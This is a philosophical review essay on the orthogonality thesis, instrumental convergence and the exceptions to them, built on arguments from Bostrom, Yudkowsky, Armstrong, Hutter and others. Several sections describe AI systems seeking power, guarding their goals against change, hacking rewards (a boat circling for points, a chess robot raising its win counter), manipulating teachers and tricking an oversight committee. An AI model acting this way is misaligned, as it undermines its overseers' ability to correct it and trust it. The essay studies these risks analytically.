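# Exceptions to the Orthogonality Thesis and What They Imply for the Safety of AI in Different Fields

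## What the orthogonality thesis claims and what counts as an exception

The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence does not determine its goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named the thesis and gave it its usual wording in *The Superintelligent Will*. He described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". An agent of more or less any intelligence, he wrote, could "in principle" have "more or less any final goal". Writers on AI risk use the thesis mainly to counter the hope that a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would also have the wisdom to be kind.

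Bostrom uses "intelligence" more narrowly than people ordinarily do, to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, whatever the goal. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who plans sensibly around all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man may still be a superb planner, and planning skill is what matters for predicting how much an agent can change the world.

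An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only because it helps achieve a final goal. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only final goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. Its instrumental goals might include studying metallurgy, earning money and being polite to its programmers. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) imagines a person pleading with such a machine as it prepares to turn their atoms into paperclips. If the machine were acting on a mathematical error, the person could point it out. Otherwise, the only effective plea would be that sparing them would lead to more paperclips.

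The words "in principle" make the thesis a claim about possibility. Bostrom adds in a footnote that this does not imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, a goal of their choosing, even if they knew how to build the intelligent part. He also hedges by repeating "more or less". Miller and colleagues take this to mean that he was describing what is typically possible, with room for odd cases, and Bostrom mentions a few himself, such as a mind too small to hold complicated motives. A single counterexample therefore does not refute the thesis, though a large class of ordinary goals that no intelligent agent could have would.

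### From strange goals to danger

The argument that AI is dangerous needs instrumental convergence as well as the possibility of a paperclip maximizer. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals will find many of the same instrumental goals useful. Bostrom lists five of these: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Even a modest final goal can lead an agent to pursue them. An agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips could, after making them, keep spending resources to check and recheck the count, as long as it had no better use for those resources.

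Goal integrity, or keeping one's final goals, is the item that bears most directly on exceptions. Miller and colleagues explain it with a paperclip maximizer that is considering a switch to making thumbtacks. It can judge the switch only by the standard it already has, the number of paperclips that would result, and by that standard switching is usually worse. If this reasoning holds, an agent that starts with a strange goal will not abandon it just because it becomes more intelligent.

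J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives some formal support for the idea that agents tend to keep their desires. It considers an agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. The agent can keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them and be certain to take the first prize. Keeping them allows two possible outcomes and changing them allows only one, so the agent's preferred outcome is more likely to be one that involves keeping them. Gallow puts the chance of keeping above one half. It is two in three if the values the agent places on the three outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution. This is a tendency in one simple kind of choice, and Gallow adds that other choices could favour a change.

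Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require goal integrity. They say that an agent that drops its goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has, because by the time it fails to take them, it no longer has the goal. A critic in a discussion of the paper on the online forum LessWrong replies with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue over two days and knows that she will lose this desire overnight unless she presses a button. If she doesn't press it, she chooses something that rules out a blue wall while she still wants one. The reply looks right for any agent that judges the whole future by its present goal. But an agent could instead judge each future moment by whatever goal it will have then. Such an agent would have no reason to protect its present goal and, as another commenter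 points out, would do best to give itself a goal that is very easy to satisfy. Whether goal integrity holds therefore depends partly on which way the agent is built to judge the future. Southan accepts in the same discussion that an AI might keep its goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, sets out how these ideas combine. If power is useful for most final goals, agents will tend by default to seek it. Given orthogonality, a highly capable agent will not necessarily have a final goal that cancels this tendency, such as human welfare or an aversion to power. The argument also assumes that developers will find it hard to be confident, before releasing an agent, that training has removed the tendency, and that a superhuman agent that wanted power would put humanity at risk of catastrophe.

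Philosophers still dispute instrumental convergence. Gallow finds that an agent with random desires leans towards keeping those desires, leaving less to chance and having more choices later, but not towards survival, resources or the rest of Bostrom's list. David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the leading defences of convergence do not show that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, just as the usefulness of money does not show that people will rob banks.

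### Four claims under one name

Weak orthogonality, the minimal version of the thesis, claims that for any kind of goal, an arbitrarily intelligent agent pursuing it can exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky formulated it in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on the online encyclopedia Arbital. The claim requires only one possible design for each goal, so particular designs may be incompatible with particular goals. For example, AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent, can care only about functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, and it would be hard to rework it into an agent that cares about diamonds in the outside world. This doesn't refute weak orthogonality, since some other design might care about diamonds.

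Strong orthogonality is the further claim that such an agent involves no difficulty beyond working out how to reach the goal. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who pay humanity a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make many of them. Strong orthogonality holds that an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them as people who want the money. The claim would be false if the agent needed a blind spot to keep it from noticing how pointless paperclips are, and the blind spot made it a worse thinker than the people working for pay.

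It is less clear how close in efficiency the two agents have to be. In comments under the article, Yudkowsky proposed counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximizer could have, say, 95 per cent of the cognitive efficiency of any other agent with the same resources. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had assumed a stricter test, in which the gap must shrink towards zero as the agents become more sophisticated. He thought Yudkowsky's 99 per cent confidence in the thesis was much too high on either test.

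Miller and colleagues also use the terms "strong" and "weak" orthogonality, which is confusing because they mean something else by them. Their strong thesis, more clearly called the all-environments version, is that almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment. Their weak thesis is only that each pairing is possible in some suitable environment.

A counterexample can refute the all-environments version of the thesis without refuting weak orthogonality. Suppose a paperclip maximizer exists among equally powerful rivals that can partly observe its goals and will deal with it only if it really comes to care about something besides paperclips. If it is intelligent enough to see this and rewrites its goals accordingly, the all-environments version is false. Weak orthogonality is unaffected, because the same machine without serious rivals would have no such reason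 to change. Miller and colleagues accept that the full thesis applies where one agent is by far the most powerful.

The likelihood claim is about which goals the AI systems people build will probably have. It is not part of the orthogonality thesis, but people often call it by the same name. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who rejects what he calls the "practical version" of the thesis. He says that anyone who accepts that version cannot regard education and knowledge as "instruments for moral betterment". His objection concerns whether learning tends to make minds morally better, and it leaves open whether a brilliant paperclip maximizer could exist.

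*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues from biology that intelligence cannot be separated from values, because evolved intelligence involves values from the start. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This may be a good account of organisms, but Bostrom had already granted that evolved creatures, including intelligent aliens, could be expected to have motives to do with food, injury or offspring. He argued that an artificial mind need not share any of them. To refute weak orthogonality, the biological argument would need the extra premise that nothing can become intelligent by another route. It could still be some evidence about which values AI is likely to have, if the methods that produce AI resemble evolution in the relevant way.

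In *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, Sasha Cooper (2022) accuses advocates of work on AI risk of treating a possibility as a likelihood. Cooper says that when challenged, they defend the easy claim that almost any motive could in theory accompany high intelligence, but then carry on as though they had established a substantial chance of hostile AI. Cooper thinks misleading language in the founding papers encourages this.

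The charge is roughly half right in Bostrom's case. He distinguishes what is possible from what is practically easy, but he also remarks that a superintelligence that cares only about the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. That claim about practice needs its own argument. Gallow's paper contains a clearer case. He moves from orthogonality to the assumption that, if nobody designs a superintelligence's desires, we should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires. But some possible desires may be more likely than others. Gallow partly concedes this at the outset, where he calls it a fair concern that an AI trained for a particular task is more likely to want to perform that task than to want any of countless other things. Tarsney avoids the problem in his version of the danger argument by using orthogonality only to deny that a superintelligence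 is guaranteed to have good goals, and leaving the rest to a separate premise about the difficulty of alignment.

### Impossible, unstable and improbable pairings

An exception to the thesis is a combination of a level of intelligence and a final goal that is impossible, unstable or improbable for some reason other than the difficulty of reaching the goal. This qualification excludes trivial cases, such as the goal of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, which no agent can reach because the goal contradicts itself.

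A pairing of a goal with a level of intelligence is impossible if no agent at that level could have that goal. Impossible pairings are the most serious grade of exception and the only one that counts directly against weak orthogonality, though the "more or less" in Bostrom's wording allows for a few isolated cases.

A pairing of intelligence and a goal is unstable if an agent could start out with both but would tend to lose one. Usually it would lose the goal, but an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid would tend to lose its intelligence. The cause of the instability determines which version of the thesis it counts against. Instability caused by powerful rivals counts against the version that covers all environments. Strong orthogonality would be false if an agent needed special machinery to keep the goal of making paperclips but none to keep the goal of being kind, and Yudkowsky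 says he would count such a difficulty against it.

Instability would not necessarily favour humans either. Christiano sees a real but less than even chance that only certain goals can last in a powerful AI that examines and retrains itself. These might be goals about the AI's own sensory data, because those may be the only ones that retraining can supervise properly, and goals friendly to humans might not last. He expects most plausible failures of orthogonality to be bad news.

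An improbable pairing of intelligence and goals could exist and last, but current methods of building AI seldom produce it. This grade of exception contradicts no version of the thesis and affects only the claim about likelihood. Philosophers may therefore find it the least interesting of the three grades, but it may be the most useful to someone deciding what to build, at least until the methods change.

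It is also the grade that makes an AI's field relevant. Bostrom thinks an AI's goals can be predictable even if the orthogonality thesis is true. One way to predict them, he suggests, is to ask who will build the system and what they will want it to do, provided that they are competent enough to give it the goal they intend. Yudkowsky adds what he calls implementation dependence, the claim that the methods available to human developers are varied enough to produce both AI that shares human values and AI that does not. If so, an AI's goals depend on how it is made. Its field, such as medicine or war, helps determine the data it learns from, the tasks it practises and the other agents it deals with, so the field would be a clue to its goals. The clue may be weak, however, because a system can master the work of a field without adopting the aims of the people who do that work.

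## Arguments that any goal can be joined to high intelligence

### Belief, desire and fact

The oldest argument for the thesis comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Someone who believes it is raining will take an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry. Bostrom uses this view to answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent mind would acquire beliefs, perhaps about what is good, that would give it certain motives. If Hume is right, a mind could hold every true belief and still have no desire to act on any of them.

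Cooper points out that philosophers have not settled whether Hume was right, and Bostrom does not make the thesis depend on the answer. He describes three ways the thesis could be true even if some beliefs motivate by themselves. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs moved it to do. It might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate. Or it might be so alien that nothing in it functions as a belief or a desire, although its makers could still give it any goal.

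Bostrom asks the reader to grant these possibilities but does not demonstrate them. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* objects to the overriding desires, arguing that nobody can directly program values into an AI. This fairly describes how developers make current models, but it concerns whether they could produce such an agent on purpose, and weak orthogonality requires only that the agent could exist.

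Yudkowsky's article on Arbital gives a version of Hume's point that needs no theory of human motivation. How many paperclips an action would produce is a question of fact, like whether the sun is shining. An agent that always takes the action with the highest count never has to consider what is good or justified. It could take a person apart for their atoms without disagreeing with anyone about the value of human life, because it never works out that value. Someone can therefore believe in objective moral truths and still accept that such an agent is possible.

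A sceptic could reply that similar reasoning would prove that some minds can think 2 + 2 = 5. Something in a mind causes each of its judgements, and one can always imagine a different cause producing a different judgement. Yudkowsky accepts that this reply works against the loosest forms of the Humean argument, and against the bare observation that there are enormously many possible minds. A commenter under the article compares that observation to claiming that some whole number must have two different prime factorizations because there are so many whole numbers. Yudkowsky answers that a mind can exchange one preference for another without changing its predictions about the physical world, whereas nobody has a comparable reason to think that a mind could get its sums wrong without any disadvantage.

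This answer seems right, and it removes an objection to weak orthogonality, but it does not show that a mind with a peculiar goal could think as efficiently as a mind with an ordinary one.

### Paying for paperclips

Yudkowsky imagines aliens who pay people to make paperclips, and uses the case to argue that an agent with that goal could pursue it just as efficiently. The paid workers have to predict how many paperclips each plan would produce and find a plan that would produce many, and they needn't like paperclips to do either. They would also remember to harvest food and do research, because starving or ignorant people make fewer paperclips. An agent that simply carries out whichever plan would produce the most paperclips has to solve the same problems and no extra ones.

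An agent that is curious only about paperclips would still study electromagnetism if that helped it make more of them. If a critic can see that neglecting the subject would mean fewer paperclips, an agent at least as good at planning as the critic would see it too.

A more recent version of the argument appears in *Orthogonality*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It argues that for every mind that could work out how to make tiny titanium cubes for a large payment, there is another possible mind with those calculations "hooked right into the action system". A person who had to sell cubes to feed their family would not stop on discovering that cubes are boring, and neither would a mind whose actions simply follow the calculation. Such a mind might get full marks in an ethics exam and still go on making cubes.

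The site is slightly more cautious than the Arbital article, claiming only that pursuing a goal for its own sake is "almost never that much harder" than pursuing it as a means to something else. Like Bostrom, it adds that this does not show how easy a goal is to instil in practice, since any method of growing AI will favour some preferences over others. Yudkowsky and Soares argue separately that gradient descent, which developers use to train neural networks through repeated small adjustments, favours complex and unintended preferences.

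The comparison with paid workers is most convincing for a single stretch of planning. The workers already have human minds, which developed with the help of curiosity, fear, affection and much else. A paperclip maximizer would have to become equally capable without those motives, and then keep its goal. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) accepts that a paperclip maximizer could do science purely as a means, but argues that this does not settle which motives would survive long reflection and competition. The comparison is therefore good evidence that an odd goal needn't make an agent a worse planner, but weaker evidence that every goal is equally easy to combine with becoming and staying intelligent.

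### AIXI and the agents that could exist

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong tries to defend the thesis without settling any dispute about morality. In a note on the online version, he says the paper will have succeeded if it forces people to argue for the view that a smart enough AI would find the right morality, instead of assuming it. He sets aside goals that concern the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated for the agent to handle. He argues that agents with almost any other goal can exist, that people able to build human-level AI could give it almost any goal, and that the same holds for superintelligence.

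His main theoretical example is AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal learning agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI acts in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action, then receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is just a number. It doesn't know how its world works, so it considers every computer program that could have produced its experience so far and gives more weight to shorter programs. It then chooses the action that leads to the highest total reward on average across those programs. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes this in one line:

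$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[ r_k + \cdots + r_m \right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\, =\, o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $a_k$, $o_k$ and $r_k$ are the action, observation and reward in cycle $k$, and $m$ is the last cycle of the agent's life. $U$ is a universal computer, which can run any program. The sum on the right covers every program $q$ that would produce exactly those observations and rewards in response to those actions. The term $\ell(q)$ is the length of $q$ in bits, so each extra bit halves the program's weight. The alternating "max" and sum signs describe how the agent plans. It assumes that it will choose the best action in each later cycle, and it averages over the observations and rewards it might receive.

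Suppose AIXI is in its last cycle and only two programs fit its experience, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter program has four times the weight. If it is correct, the left button earns 1 point and the right button earns nothing. If the longer program is correct, the left button earns nothing and the right button earns 3 points. The weighted totals are 4 for left and 3 for right, so AIXI presses left. If the longer program predicted 5 points for the right button, AIXI would press right.

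The formula matters for orthogonality because its rewards can stand for anything. Someone could tie them to paperclips, chess victories or human happiness without changing the rest of the formula, and the agent would learn and plan the same way.

AIXI is the best possible agent only on average. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable worlds, with simpler worlds weighted more heavily. Another agent may do better in a particular world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that if the weights are badly chosen, AIXI may never come to act optimally.

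Nobody could build AIXI, because no computer program can calculate its choices. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) shows that by default AIXI is not even limit-computable, contrary to Hutter's earlier description. This means that no program can approach the right answer through an endless series of improving guesses. Rough approximations exist, and Hutter reports that one learned Pac-Man, noughts and crosses and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without knowing the rules.

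Like its computable variant AIXI-tl, AIXI is limited to pursuing the rewards themselves, and would do just as well by its own standard if it could fake them. Hutter lists manipulating or threatening a teacher to get more reward among the behaviours to consider. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend the design to any continuous utility function, which is roughly any rule for scoring the agent's whole history of actions and observations in which the very distant future makes little difference. They prove that a best strategy exists for each such rule. This allows many more goals, but the score still depends on what the agent does and perceives, not directly on the state of the outside world.

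Armstrong avoids the problem in another example by imagining a vast computer outside the universe that predicts events and advises an obedient agent inside it, which could have any measurable goal. Neither this computer nor AIXI could exist physically. In comments on Arbital, Christiano calls the case of agents with unlimited computing power the only robust argument for orthogonality, and adds that it has no bearing on efficiency.

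Armstrong extends the argument to physically possible agents by supposing that an agent like AIXI tries to design an AI that could run in the real world and would serve the agent's goal. If it succeeds, that AI can exist, even though its designer cannot. Someone who rejects the thesis for a particular goal has to claim that the designer would fail, that a human society with a million years, huge resources and a powerful motive would also fail, and that no course of evolution or training could produce such an AI. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinary.

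These claims do sound extraordinary, but the thought experiment assumes that the designer would succeed. If some goal made efficient thought impossible, even a perfect designer could not build an efficient thinker with that goal. Armstrong's strongest argument treats a whole society as a single agent. A society with enough incentive could pursue almost any goal effectively, which extends Yudkowsky's point about paid workers to a larger scale.

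### Could people build them?

The thesis is trivially true for some designs of human-level AI. If programmers write an agent's utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes, as a separate component, they can replace it with another. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* objects that classical decision theory assumes this separation between knowledge and values from the start. The objection is fair, since a design with a replaceable goal doesn't prove that all minds have replaceable goals. However, Armstrong accepts that humans and neural networks may have no separate utility function, and he offers other arguments for those cases.

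One argument is based on the variety of human motives. If people can build human-level AI, they could probably copy any goal a human has ever had, including those of saints, serial killers and people who enjoyed public executions. They could then push those goals further, for instance by rewarding a saintly AI for ever more saintly behaviour. More speculatively, they could take the mind of a dedicated charity worker and replace "saving lives" with "maximizing paperclips".

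Another argument relies on threats. A person with a gun to their head may put great effort and skill into a task that means nothing to them. Armstrong proposes an AI with two parts that works the same way. One part is highly capable, and its main goal is its own survival. The other, which doesn't need to be very intelligent, measures progress towards some goal and punishes or erases the capable part if progress stops. In a gentler version, the capable part receives an internal reward for its work, much as a company pays an employee.

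Whether this machine has the imposed goal depends on what counts as having one. Armstrong uses a behavioural test in which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. The combined machine passes this test, but the thinking part's only final goal is to stay alive. Armstrong expects that a thinking part resembling a human would eventually adopt the imposed goal, as some hostages come to side with their captors. As long as the threat keeps working, it may matter little to anyone the machine could harm whether the thinking part has adopted the goal.

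Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable for superintelligence, because people would have to create it through some process, such as repeated self-improvement, that might not be able to reach every goal. He says the thesis could fail through "convergence", where every superintelligence that people designed would end up with one of a few goals, or through "incompleteness", where large classes of goals would merely be out of reach.

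Armstrong thinks convergence is unlikely because designers would be trying to prevent it. An AI that wanted to preserve its goals would also have reason to guard against drift when it built a more intelligent successor. Convergence would have to occur despite all these precautions. Armstrong also asks why failures to instil a goal should all lead to the same few goals rather than to many different ones. He admits that his case against incompleteness is weaker.

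Armstrong also argues from oracles, superintelligent systems that accurately answer questions about the world. Someone could connect an oracle to a human-level AI with any goal. The human-level AI would ask what each action would lead to and choose the one that best served its goal. Together, the two would act as a superintelligence with that goal. Armstrong says that anyone who denies this possibility must also deny that people could build an oracle, even though every superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its actions. The argument assumes that the oracle has no aims that would distort its answers, and that the human-level AI could think of the right questions.

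A similar proposal puts a committee of human-level AIs in charge of checking a superintelligence's actions. Armstrong concedes that this fails if the superintelligence is clever enough to trick any committee, so the proposal supports the thesis only for moderate superintelligence.

Cooper objects that Armstrong argues mainly against a stronger version of convergence than his opponents need. Most superintelligences could have similar goals even if people could build oracles and some superintelligences had very odd goals. Armstrong does not claim to have ruled this out. He says that his arguments make the thesis more likely to be true of agents that people could build, but do not prove it. In practical terms, he concludes only that designers cannot count on intelligence to supply good goals.

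### Skill at earning any reward

The philosopher Leonard Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that to undermine the thesis, opponents would need to show that an agent must have particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. He cites reinforcement learning as evidence against such a requirement. In this method, a system tries actions, and training strengthens whatever earns reward under a reward function that comes from outside the system. Developers can use the same method to make a system excellent at earning almost any reward, including a simple game score.

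An agent's reward need not match what its designers wanted. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing each circuit to reach them just after they reappeared. Although its boat kept catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way, its average score was 20 per cent higher than that of human players.

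DeepMind (2020) explains that giving rewards along the way can make a task easier to learn, but can also change which strategy is best. For this agent, the best strategy was to go in circles, and it learned to do that well. A more skilful agent would just have circled more efficiently.

*A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) presents a way to reduce such behaviour. The system pursues the reward but must also stay close to a reference pattern of behaviour. In a race, that pattern might come from ordinary players, who do not circle in a lagoon. This remedy changes what training favours, so it does not depend on the system becoming intelligent enough to stop circling on its own.

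Dung's argument moves from rewards to final goals by using an undemanding idea of a goal, in which describing a system's goals is a way of describing patterns in its behaviour. By that standard, the boat's goal was to collect points. But *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that a reward shapes an agent without necessarily becoming what the agent wants. Evolution, for example, selected humans for reproduction, yet humans invented birth control. If trained systems are like this, reinforcement learning shows that skill can develop under almost any reward, but not that developers can choose the resulting goal by choosing the reward.

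Dung himself mentions several limits. A system may learn nothing if reward comes too rarely. The argument may not extend to systems trained without reward. Their final goals are harder to identify, and on one view he cites, they cannot have goals at all. Nobody has shown that a system could learn to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks from almost any reward. If a system can learn such broad ability only from some rewards, then broad ability indirectly restricts goals.

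The last limit matters most, because skill at a boat game is far from superintelligence. Today's most broadly capable models do not learn everything from an arbitrary reward. Wyeth and Hutter note that the main initial training for these models is predicting the next piece of text, though reinforcement learning still plays an important part. Genewein and colleagues suggest that such training can be seen as a limited approximation of ideal prediction, to which developers could add planning, as in AIXI. If that is right, broad ability might come largely from prediction, and many different rewards could then direct it. Genewein and colleagues leave open how closely current systems match this description.

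### From possible to easy to likely

The case for weak orthogonality is very strong. If computing power is unlimited, AIXI and its extensions come close to providing an agent for every goal that someone can express as a score. The payment argument gives good reason to think that realistic agents could have strange goals too. Even *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, which rejects much of what people infer from the thesis, concedes that a highly intelligent paperclip maximizer is possible.

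It is less certain that all goals are equally easy to combine with intelligence. The forum post *Orthogonality is expensive* summarizes Beren's argument that complete generality is too inefficient, so real systems will give up some of it to specialize in recurring patterns. Yudkowsky replies to a different view, that every AI will come to value all sapient life. Someone who holds this view would have to explain why efficient shortcuts exist for working out how to protect life but not for working out how to make paperclips. This is a good reply to the hope that only kind agents can be efficient, but it doesn't exclude smaller differences in efficiency between goals. Christiano suggests that a powerful agent may need constant effort to stop processes inside it from spreading for their own sake, and that an agent with simple values might need less.

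None of the four arguments shows how likely AI is to have any particular goal. The name of the thesis may mislead people about this, since many readers take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". When Cooper polled people about what the thesis implies, 14 of 16 chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. The samples were tiny, and Cooper acknowledges problems with the wording, but the results differed widely for a claim that people often use as a premise.

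Intelligence and goals could be strongly correlated even if everything Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Armstrong and Dung argue is true. Cooper gives the example of a world where AI compatible with humans is not much harder to build than other kinds. Most advanced AI in that world would be compatible with humans, because most developers want it to be. Armstrong likewise expects that particular teams using particular methods will build the first human-level AIs, and that these teams will probably aim for a small part of the space of possible goals. How close they come depends on the training. The CoastRunners agent, for example, earned an excellent score without doing what its developers intended.

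## Limits from memory, computing cost and goals about the agent itself

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis accept that it has exceptions. Armstrong writes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false", so he excludes goals that are too complicated for the agent or that concern its own intelligence.

These exclusions may weaken the thesis very little. According to the Arbital article, orthogonality matters because it implies that people could build a kind AI and that an AI they got wrong would not become kind on its own. An exception would undermine the first implication if it ruled out kind goals, and the second if it ruled out unkind ones. Its importance therefore depends on which goals it excludes and whether it makes them impossible, unstable or merely improbable.

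### Goals too big for the mind

Bostrom notes that a mind with too little memory cannot hold complicated motives. A thermostat, for example, cannot store a theory of justice. He adds that an agent may have a goal only if the goal is connected to its decision-making. Saving a complete account of human ethics on the same disk as a chess program would not give the program ethical goals, because the program does not use that file when it chooses a move. To use it, the program would have to work out how each option bears on the file's contents, which takes processing power and perhaps intelligence.

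Armstrong gives more extreme cases. An agent could not function as an intelligent being on any reasonable scale if describing its goal took five planets' worth of material, or if it needed twenty years each time it checked that goal.

These pairings are strictly impossible, but the limit has little effect on the goals people usually worry about. Human brains hold human values, so a machine with at least human-level intelligence should have room for them too. Where the limit does have an effect, it favours simple goals. Kindness is probably not simple, since caring about people takes much more detail to specify than counting grains of sand.

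### When part of a goal costs more than it is worth

An agent with enough memory to store its whole goal might still choose to delete some of it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes three circumstances in which an AI would not want to preserve its utility function, all of which arise because the utility function exists physically. In one, storing it takes up a significant amount of space that the agent could use for other things.

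Bostrom's version of the condition compares the cost of keeping part of a goal with the chance that it will ever make a difference. Adding the size of that difference gives a simple rule. The agent gains by dropping a clause of its goal when

$$c > p \times L$$

where $c$ is the cost of keeping the clause, $p$ is the chance that it will ever matter, and $L$ is the loss if it matters and is missing. The agent measures both the cost and the loss by its present goal, including the clause it is thinking of dropping.

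Suppose, using invented numbers, that a paperclip maximizer's goal includes a long clause about how to count paperclips that have melted together. The memory and processing that the clause uses could instead produce 50 more paperclips. The agent estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will ever need the clause, in which case it would lose 20,000 paperclips by not having it. The expected loss from deleting the clause is 20 paperclips, which is less than the gain of 50, so the agent should delete it. If the agent would instead lose 100,000 paperclips, the expected loss would be 100 and it should keep the clause.

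Miller and colleagues describe an agent that pursues one goal if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Once the agent has proved the conjecture, the second goal can never apply, and the only reason to delete it is to save memory. In the rule, $p$ is now zero, so deletion is justified if storing that goal takes any memory at all. Deleting it would change what the agent stores but not how it behaves.

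Omohundro thinks an agent is probably unlikely to delete clauses of its goal to save storage. That seems right for powerful agents, which would usually have plenty of memory. If they did delete any, they would choose the ones they judged least important. This is a form of instability, but the rest of the goal would remain.

However, an agent that underestimates how often a clause will matter may delete something important and then have no motive to restore it. A clause that protects people in a rare emergency would be as exposed to this mistake as one about melted paperclips, because both seldom apply.

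The same kind of trade-off can lead an agent to give up intelligence while keeping its goal. Bostrom points out that an agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence, and might prefer to have less if intelligence uses many resources. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. An agent with a modest goal could do something similar once thinking used more resources than it was worth. This case is more interesting than the usual example of an agent that wants to be stupid, because the agent's goal does not have to be about intelligence.

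### Goals about the agent itself

An agent that wants to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long, and Armstrong finds it hard to see how it could have become intelligent. The desire can also be indirect, as when an agent wants to impress people who want it to be less efficient. These pairings of goal and intelligence are possible, since the agent could start at any level of intelligence, but they are unstable. They offer little reassurance about safety, because before making itself stupid, the agent might use its intelligence to ensure that nobody could ever make it clever again.

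Armstrong's most technical example uses the logician Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent system of mechanical proof rules covering basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. One of these is known as the system's Gödel statement. Armstrong imagines an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of itself. If the agent became that version, it could not prove the statement.

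This may be just a very frustrating goal rather than an exception. Armstrong allows agents to have logically impossible goals, such as disproving modus ponens, the rule that "if A then B" and "A" together give "B". An intelligent agent would soon see that this amounts to proving classical logic inconsistent, which he says mathematicians have occasionally attempted. An agent could presumably want to prove its future self's Gödel statement in the same way, and keep failing.

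A clearer example is Omohundro's agent whose utility is the total time that the utility function stored inside it has the value zero. The agent can best maximize this by overwriting that function. Omohundro calls this design very obscure and says that probably no one would want to build it. Bostrom gives a more natural example, an agent whose final goal is to become an agent motivated by compassion. This agent would become kinder, but only because it already wanted to be compassionate, and another agent could want to become ruthless instead.

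The *LessWrong* post *Self reference breaks the orthogonality thesis* treats goals about the agent itself as an exception to the thesis. It acknowledges that Arbital's definition may already allow for them, because self-reference can make a goal too hard to compute. A reader replies that the thesis claims only that intelligence and goals are independent in principle. This is a good reply because goals that refer to the agent's own mind are a small and unusual class.

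A goal can also refer to the agent itself without the designers noticing. Omohundro describes a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If its goal is to make the number in the register as large as possible, it can stop playing chess and increase the number directly. To an observer, the robot might seem to have lost interest in chess once it became clever enough to reach its own register. Miller and colleagues argue that the observer was mistaken about the goal. An agent whose goal was to win at chess would refuse to switch from playing to changing the register, because it would then win fewer games.

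The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked the mathematician Olle Häggström why a paperclip maximizer could not realize that preserving ecosystems was a worthier goal. Häggström replied, using similar reasoning, that an AI that switched goals for this reason must have had a different goal all along, something like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim (Häggström, 2021, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*).

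This is consistent, but it makes goal integrity less useful for prediction. People usually have to infer an AI's goal from its past behavior. If they can explain every later change by saying they inferred the wrong goal, they cannot use the idea that agents keep their goals to predict what a particular AI will do next.

### Tegmark's physics challenge

Häggström's earlier paper, *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), examines self-referential contradictions alongside three other possible weaknesses in the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses. One of these is the physicist Max Tegmark's "physics challenge", which concerns whether a superintelligence could have a well-defined final goal at all. Häggström considers both self-reference and the physics challenge far from conclusive, but he thinks they justify some caution about predictions based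 on the two theses, and more work on where the theses apply.

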